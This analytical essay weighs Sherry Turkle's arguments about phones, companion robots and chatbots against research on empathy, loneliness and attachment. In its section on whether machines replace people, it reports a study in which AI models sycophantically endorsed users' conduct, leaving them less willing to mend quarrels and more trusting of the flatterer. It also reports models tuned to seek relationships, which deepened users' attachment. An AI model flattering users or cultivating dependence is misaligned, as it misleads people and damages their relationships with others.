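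*Changes in dispositional empathy in American college students over time* (Konrath, O'Brien and Hsing, 2011) combined 72 samples of students, 13,737 people in all, who had filled in the same questionnaire between 1979 and 2009. Scores fell on two of the questionnaire's four parts, empathic concern (sympathy for people in trouble) and perspective taking (trying to see things as someone else does). They didn't change on the other two, which cover involvement with fictional characters and distress at other people's emergencies. Most of the fall came after 2000.

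The researchers were less sure of the cause than Turkle suggests. In *Empathy*, a 2010 University of Michigan news release, Konrath says only that more exposure to media "could be one factor". Some of the timing also weakens Turkle's explanation, because Facebook didn't exist until 2004.

Konrath's remark that students had become "about 40 percent lower in empathy" made the result famous. Using the paper's figures, Language Log's *Psycho kids today* (2012) put the drop in average scores at about 10% for concern and 8% for perspective taking. Those percentages slightly understate the change, because the fall in concern was moderate to large relative to the spread between students. Language Log's more serious objections were that researchers had mostly surveyed whichever students were easy to reach, and that people who fill in an empathy questionnaire may be describing how they would like to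 appear.

Konrath, Breithaupt and colleagues (2024), in *Empathy trends in American youth between 1979 and 2018*, extended the analysis by nine years and found that both concern and perspective taking had risen since 2009. Two large national surveys, one of college freshmen and one of school pupils, showed a similar trend, which partly answers the complaint about convenience samples of students. By 2018, scores had almost returned to the highs of the 1970s, according to the Lilly Family School of Philanthropy (2024), where Konrath works. Vitaglione and Van Allen (2024), in *Is Trait Empathy Still Declining in American College Students?*, found that the more intellectual kind of empathy was still falling, but had only 178 participants.

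This is strong evidence against Turkle's explanation. If dealing with people through screens erodes empathy, it should have kept falling in the decade when almost every student acquired a smartphone. She could reply that something else raised empathy and hid the damage. The Great Recession is a candidate, since *The Kids Are Alright* (Konrath, Davis and colleagues, 2022) dates the turnaround to it. But if so, something else could equally have caused the earlier fall, and the decline she cited in 2011 is only weak evidence for her explanation.

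This is also a problem for Turkle's broader view of empathy. "Empathy happens best face to face," she told CNN in *Empathy is on the rise in young people* (Lumer, 2024). Yet high-school seniors reported more empathy in the same years that they were seeing less of their friends. Either teenagers can learn empathy in other ways, or the questionnaires don't measure what Turkle means by it. The second is quite possible, because someone can sincerely agree that she tries to see everybody's side and still do her email while her grandmother talks. But if so, Turkle can't use the same kind of questionnaire as proof that empathy has declined.

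### Are phones making the young lonely?

The rise in loneliness is better documented. *Worldwide increases in adolescent loneliness* (Twenge, Haidt and colleagues, 2021) draws on about a million fifteen- and sixteen-year-olds' answers to questions about feeling lonely at school. Between 2012 and 2018, loneliness rose in 36 of 37 countries. It was also higher when more students had smartphones, as Turkle would predict, but many other things changed in those years.

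Jonathan Haidt's *The Anxious Generation* (2024) argued to a wide public that smartphones and social media caused a collapse in teenagers' mental health. Reviewing it in Nature, the psychologist Candice Odgers replied that researchers had looked hard for large effects and mostly found small and mixed ones, and that troubled teenagers may be drawn to social media in the first place. A well-known study by Orben and Przybylski (2019) supports her. It used surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology accounted for at most 0.4% of the differences in their well-being. Haidt and his supporters answer that this average combines girls on Instagram with boys watching television. They also say that comparing heavy users with light ones misses the harm to everybody when a whole school moves its social life online. Brad is harmed in this second way, though a survey would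 record him as a non-user.

Facebook opened to American colleges one after another, which allows a test of that second argument. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared colleges that had just gained access with colleges still waiting. Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job. This is some of the best evidence that social media can do harm, and it comes from the years when Turkle was interviewing. The Facebook of 2005 had no smartphone app and no endless video, so the result doesn't apply directly to the present.

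Experiments in which people give up social media also find benefits, though usually small ones. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) paid about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users to deactivate their accounts before the 2020 election, most for one week and the rest for six. The longer break improved users' emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. An earlier trial, Allcott and colleagues' *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), bears on the old dispute over what social media replaces. People who left Facebook for four weeks spent more time with friends and family, as Turkle would hope, but also more time watching television alone, as Tufekci would expect.

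Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) blocked the internet on people's phones for two weeks. In their trial of 467 people, well-being, mental health and sustained attention all improved, and participants spent more time with others in person. Participants could still call and text, so the trial supports Turkle's argument about the always-available internet but does not test her account of Julia, who could have taken part and kept texting as before.

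Results on loneliness conflict. Hunt and colleagues (2018), in *No More FOMO*, asked some of 143 students to limit Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat to ten minutes a day each. After three weeks, these students were less lonely than those who carried on as usual. Calvert and colleagues (2025) followed 295 young adults who chose to cut back on social media for a week. They reported less anxiety and depression, but their loneliness didn't change. The study had no comparison group, so cutting back may not have caused the improvements. If Turkle is right that solitude is a skill, a week is probably too short to learn it, and people who give up their phones might feel worse before they feel better.

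Goodyear and colleagues (2025) compared 1,227 pupils at 30 English schools and found no better well-being where phone rules were strict, although school bans ought to help because they apply to everyone at once. Pupils at the strict schools didn't spend less time on their phones over the whole day, so the result is better evidence about the rules than about the effects of phone use.

Most of this research measures mood, but Turkle's complaint was about attention. Dwyer, Kushlev and Dunn (2018) came closer to testing that complaint in *Smartphones undermine enjoyment of face-to-face social interactions*. They sent more than 300 people to eat at a café with friends or family, and asked some groups to keep their phones on the table and others to put them away. Those with phones on the table felt more distracted and enjoyed the meal slightly less. The effect was small and came from a single meal,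 but it directly supports keeping phones away from dinner.

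## Companion machines: when performed care seems enough

Unlike a phone, which usually connects its user to another person, a companion robot has nobody at the other end. Turkle's case against such robots rests mainly on what she saw when she gave them to old people. One was Paro, a furry mechanical seal that costs about $6,000 and reacts to touch and to about 500 English words. Another was My Real Baby, a robot doll that cries for its bottle.

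### Andy, Miriam and Edna

Andy, seventy-six, lived in a nursing home where his children no longer visited him. In *Alone Together*, Turkle describes giving him a My Real Baby. He named it Minnie, dressed it in a baseball cap and kept it on his windowsill (pp. 109–111). After three months he renamed it Edith, after his ex-wife, and began telling it things he had never said to her. He talked about his guilt over the divorce and his hope that they might get back together, perhaps after death. He knew it was a toy, but seeing it in the morning felt "like somebody is watching over you".

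Jonathan, a former computer technician down the hall, first took his robot doll apart with a screwdriver, until he reached a chip whose workings he couldn't see. Within months he had stopped mentioning its program and was telling it about his loneliness, because it "wouldn't criticize me" (pp. 111–112). Turkle thinks that Andy would rather have talked to a person, but that Jonathan preferred the robot (p. 119). A regular visitor might therefore have replaced Andy's doll, but probably not Jonathan's.

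Miriam, seventy-two, confided in a Paro, a robotic seal, with the nurses' encouragement. Turkle grants that the seal met her wish to tell her story, though it did not care about her or the story (pp. 106–107). Tim's mother lived in the same home, where she used to sit all day staring at a wall. He was grateful for the robot because it made it "easier to walk out that door" (p. 107). Turkle worries that adult children who feel less guilty will eventually visit less. Tim still came several times a week, so his case shows the relief but not the drop in visits that she fears.

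Edna, eighty-two, lived in her own house and saw her two-year-old great-granddaughter, Amy, about every two weeks. She was hugging and feeding Amy when Turkle's team arrived with a My Real Baby. For most of the next hour, Edna fed the doll, worried about hurting it and ignored Amy. She hushed Amy because "the baby's sleeping" (pp. 116–118). When the researchers asked Edna whether she would like a My Real Baby at home, she said, "No. Why would I?"

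The scene is uncomfortable, and it is the only one of these cases in which a robot visibly drew someone away from a person in the room. But it was a single morning with a new gadget, and a research team had come to watch Edna use it. One of Turkle's students said that nobody would have been so upset if a beautiful cat had distracted her (p. 119).

However, Turkle also reports that, over years of study, most residents who could choose between a robot and one of her researchers chose the researcher (p. 105). She gives no figures, and her assistants, whom she calls "intelligent, kind, and physically appealing", were probably better company than an overworked nurse. Even so, the finding suggests that residents had not simply come to see robots as better than people. At one poorly funded home, the women were much more interested in a young male assistant than in the Paro he was trying to introduce.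 The management ended the study, and his visits stopped.

### "Robots or no one"

Turkle's moral objection is that these robots only pretended to care. But Andy felt better, so why should this matter?

Part of her answer comes from psychoanalysis, which holds that patients are cured by examining how they relate to the therapist, not by telling secrets. A patient who has trouble with control, for example, will fight the therapist over appointment times and money, and they then examine the fight (p. 113). A robot offers no such resistance. Turkle calls Andy's and Jonathan's robots "one-half of a good idea" and thinks a person working alongside them might supply the other half. This view is more generous than her conclusion, which rules out such conversations with robots altogether.

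Brooks and Breazeal both defended the idea of robot emotions. Turkle's best reply is that designers choose a robot's expressions for their effect on people: "Our responses are their design template" (p. 287). A sad face built to move us is poor evidence that a robot is sad, whether or not it feels anything. The point applies at least as well to chatbots, which learn to talk about feelings from human writing and ratings.

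People perform care too, as Turkle's colleagues had objected. One contributor to an online discussion thought that most nurses keep their distance to stay sane (p. 123). Turkle replies that homes make the job "robot ready" when they underpay staff and script their work (p. 107). This is a good criticism of nursing homes, but it doesn't help someone whose carer is hurting them now.

A car accident had left Richard, a former colleague of Turkle's, severely disabled. In a rehabilitation centre, one aide pulled him by the hair and another dragged him by his tubes. "A robot would never do that," he said, but he still preferred the aide to a robot because she "had a story" and he could find out about it (pp. 281–282). Turkle treats Richard's preference as wisdom and Jonathan's as a sign that he distrusts people. She also reports that some old people would rather have a robot bathe them (p. 122).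 It is not clear why Richard's choice should count for more than theirs.

Turkle is more convincing when she says that "robots or no one" is a false choice. When students in her seminar on medical robots were arguing over a machine that flips patients in bed, a woman whose mother had recently died said she would rather have had hydraulic arms that she could slip her own arms into, so that she could lift her mother herself (pp. 290–291). This is the book's best example of realtechnik. Porter, a sixty-year-old widower, made the more ordinary case that robots could do the "grunt work" and leave nurses time for the rest. Turkle answers that trust often grows out of this work, as it does when parents feed and change a baby (pp. 291–292).

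She gave Laine Perfas (2026) much the same answer about chatbots in *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What's the harm?* Of course there won't be enough carers, she said, if you take away the funding and build data centres. This seems right as a political argument, but the choice was still real for Andy on a particular evening. Turkle admits that some homes were so bleak that she and her team "wanted to cast our lot with the robots" (p. 120).

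### Do the machines comfort anyone?

The largest test of Paro is an Australian trial of 415 people with dementia in 28 care homes, which Wendy Moyle and colleagues published in 2017 as *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms*. Some homes got Paro, some got the same seal with its robotic features switched off, and the rest continued their usual care. Residents in the first two groups had the seal to themselves for fifteen minutes, three times a week, for ten weeks.

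In video recordings, residents with the working Paro showed more pleasure and less agitation than those who had usual care, although a standard agitation questionnaire showed no difference. Residents looked at and talked to the working seal more than the switched-off one, but it did no more for their mood or agitation. This fits Turkle's claim that responsiveness draws people in. It also suggests that much of the comfort came from having something soft to hold, which weakens the case for buying a $6,000 robot.

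Smaller trials have had more favourable results. Hayley Robinson and colleagues (2013), in *The Psychosocial Effects of a Companion Robot*, followed 40 residents in New Zealand and found that those who spent time with Paro became less lonely than those who did other activities. But the residents who used Paro did so in groups and talked to each other about it, so some of the benefit may have come from the company. Yen and colleagues (2024) pooled trials in care homes and found that robots reduced depression and loneliness. None of this supports the idea that a robot has to isolate its user, and a Paro in a shared lounge may bring residents together.

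Chatbots comfort people too, at least for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that a short chat with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as a chat with another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. Feeling heard explained much of the effect, so Turkle was right about why these machines comfort people.

But the person in that comparison was a stranger, and the chat was brief. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues (2026) ran a longer comparison in *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot in reducing loneliness over time?* They had about 300 first-year students either text a randomly chosen fellow student, text a supportive chatbot or keep a very short journal every day for two weeks. Texting a fellow student reduced loneliness, while texting the chatbot did no better than keeping the journal. This is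 some of the best evidence for Turkle's view that a performance of care isn't enough, because the chatbot was designed to be supportive and the other student might not have been.

### Do they take the place of people?

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text or to one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation. On average, participants ended slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it is unclear whether using one caused either change.

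Heavier users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, a result that made headlines. But participants chose how much to use it beyond the minimum, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more. The factors that the researchers assigned at random made little consistent difference.

Surveys have the same problem. A Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that a third had used AI as a companion, and that those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness (404 Media, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, November 2026). But about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone without such a friendship used AI as a companion, roughly four in five companion users would still have one, so most of them haven't replaced their friends with machines.

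The strongest evidence on how AI companions affect attachment comes from Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They randomly assigned more than 3,500 people to AI models adjusted to be more or less "relationship-seeking" in conversation. Over four weeks, the relationship-seeking versions became less appealing, but people grew more attached to them and keener on AI companionship in future. A month of use brought no detectable benefit to their psychological or social health. These results seem to fit Turkle's comparison of robot companions to slot machines, with just enough excitement "to keep us in the game" (p. 295).

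Turkle still thinks the machines also lower what people expect of each other. "We start to judge our human interactions by what the chatbot can deliver," she told Hayes (2026), in *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*. The closest experimental evidence is *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues. They found that eleven AI models endorsed users' behaviour about 50% more often than people did. Participants who talked to a flattering model about a quarrel became surer that they were right and less willing to resolve it, and they trusted the flattering model more.

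That is a real effect on how people treat each other, but it came from short exchanges, and the researchers measured what people intended to do. The effect also comes from flattery, which developers could reduce. Turkle makes the broader claim that any machine companion teaches people to want less, and testing that would take years.

### What she foresaw, and what has changed

Turkle predicted that people would stop caring about the Turing test, in which a program tries to convince a judge that it is human, long before a machine could pass it. They would ask instead whether their machines loved them (p. 286). She was right that attachment doesn't depend on intelligence, as Andy's attachment to a doll had already shown. In *The Empathy Gap*, published in Psychotherapy Networker, she dates the robotic moment to the early 2000s.

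The companion app Replika had devoted users from 2017, but mass use of companion machines followed the fluent chatbots that appeared from late 2022. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in a Turing test took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Millions of people became attached to machines at about the time the machines could pass for human in conversation, and that skill probably helped.

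She also overestimated how much a machine's body matters. She cites Kidd's finding that people felt more strongly about robots than about characters on a screen (p. 114). Even in the preface to the 2017 edition (published in Italian in Turkle, 2019, *Insieme ma soli*), she describes the "Darwinian" buttons that robots press as eye contact, copying people's movements and saying their names. A chatbot on a phone can do only the last of these. The company that Breazeal founded to sell a home robot, Jibo, had failed by 2019. Turkle had less excuse for this mistake than most, because she began her career arguing about ELIZA, a text-only program from the 1960s that students wanted to be alone with.

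Some of Turkle's scenes of people reluctant to give up their robots have aged very well. When Kidd tried to collect his diet robot from a woman named Rose, she avoided his calls, kept it for two extra weeks and then followed it to his car to say goodbye (p. 114). Old people told Turkle that their My Real Babies were "lost". In August 2025, OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with a newer one, and so many attached users protested that the company brought GPT-4o back within days.

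Several of Turkle's objections to robots depended on how little the robots understood. She wrote that people's stories fall "on deaf ears" (p. 113), which was true of My Real Baby. A current chatbot could follow Andy's account of his divorce, remember it a month later and tell him that he was being unfair to Edith. One teenager told Turkle that a robot would at least remember everything he said, unlike his father with his BlackBerry (p. 294), and chatbots now offer this as a feature. A chatbot could in principle even offer the resistance that Turkle values in a therapist, though Cheng's results suggest that users prefer not to get it.

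Turkle's objection that a machine has nothing at stake has held up best. She told Laine Perfas that a chatbot "doesn't care if you cook pasta or kill yourself". Her worry about Tim has also held up, because it is about what happens to a person who leaves the caring to a machine, and a cleverer machine would only make that easier.

Turkle is too certain that machines will always lack feelings. In 2011 she wrote that "the robot can feel nothing at all" (p. 282). In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues (2024) argue that some AI systems have a realistic possibility of being conscious in the near future. If companion machines could feel, Turkle would lose her simplest argument, but a companion that could feel and was unable to leave would raise a different moral problem.

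### From "addiction" to a "gateway drug"

In her new 2017 preface, Turkle moves closer to the language of harmful substances, comparing digital technology to sugary fizzy drinks, which people took more than a century to recognise as bad for them. She warns of computer psychotherapists and presents robots and social media as exploiting the same wishes, to be noticed and not to be alone. Bostick, in *Outsourcing Empathy?*, reads the preface as giving up the division between the book's two halves, since we now "carry our robots in our back pockets".

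The preface is also blunter than the book. Turkle writes that people were "cheap dates" for robots because, during human evolution, only other people had responded to them with signs of empathy. On The Society Pages, Patella-Rey imagined the theorist Donna Haraway shouting, "what about dogs?!"

In *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), her book on chatbots, Turkle returns to the main argument of *Alone Together*. MIT STS's *Artificial Intimacy*, a page describing the book, gives its thesis as "pretend empathy is empathy enough", which is nearly the phrase she used about nursing homes in 2011. Her account of the link between machines and online life has changed. She used to describe a "tentative symbiosis" that worked in both directions, but she now sees social media as coming first and calls it "the gateway drug to artificial intimacy". In the Harvard Gazette's *Why virtual isn't actual, especially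 when it comes to friends* (2023), she said that life online got people used to "treating programs as people".

This is hard to reconcile with her earlier refusal to talk of addiction. It is also a stronger causal claim, and the evidence for it is thin. The Gallup figures are compatible with habituation, since most young companion users have good friends. But in *The Rise of AI Companions*, Yutong Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied more than 1,100 users of the companion service Character.AI and found that people with smaller social networks were more likely to go there for companionship. That looks more like disappointment, the other explanation in *Alone Together*, or simply a shortage of company. Even if heavy social media users turned out to be heavy chatbot users, both habits might have the same cause. A better test would be whether people who give up social media also lose interest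 in chatbots.

Turkle now has a more specific remedy: chatbots should stop using the first person, which she calls their "original sin" because there is no "I" there. Developers reply that people will treat machines as human anyway. According to Cooperman (2026), in *Artificial Intimacy*, Turkle answers that naming your car is only projection. This is her old distinction between the doll and the robot, and it is fair. But Paro never spoke, and Miriam still confided in it. Dropping "I" would make chatbots more honest, but it might not make people less attached to them.

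Turkle tested her own resistance by having a research associate feed her memoir to ChatGPT and tell it to play her mother, who died in 1968. According to So, the replies sounded wrong to Turkle and were full of clichés, but she couldn't look away, and she asked the chatbot why her mother had left her father.

The review extracts on Sherry Turkle's website are mostly favorable to *Artificial Intimacy*, though an author's site naturally selects favorable reviews. Becky Hogge of the Financial Times wrote that the book "argues strongly" that chatbots are inadequate companions. The publicity goes further than the evidence. Hachette Book Group's publicity for *Artificial Intimacy* (2026) says that technology is producing a generation "more alienated, depressed, and lonely than ever before", which none of the chatbot trials has shown. The MIT page says that over 70% of teenagers "rely on" AI for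 companionship and emotional support. That figure seems to come from a 2025 Common Sense Media survey, in which 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once and about a third had used one for social interaction or relationships.

In the Los Angeles Review of Books, Andrew McDiarmid noted Turkle's admission that sometimes the only advantage of the real is that it is real. She still has to answer the question her graduate students asked about Edna. The answer is obvious to someone who already values the real, but Jonathan, who found it easier to talk to a robot, would need another reason to prefer it.
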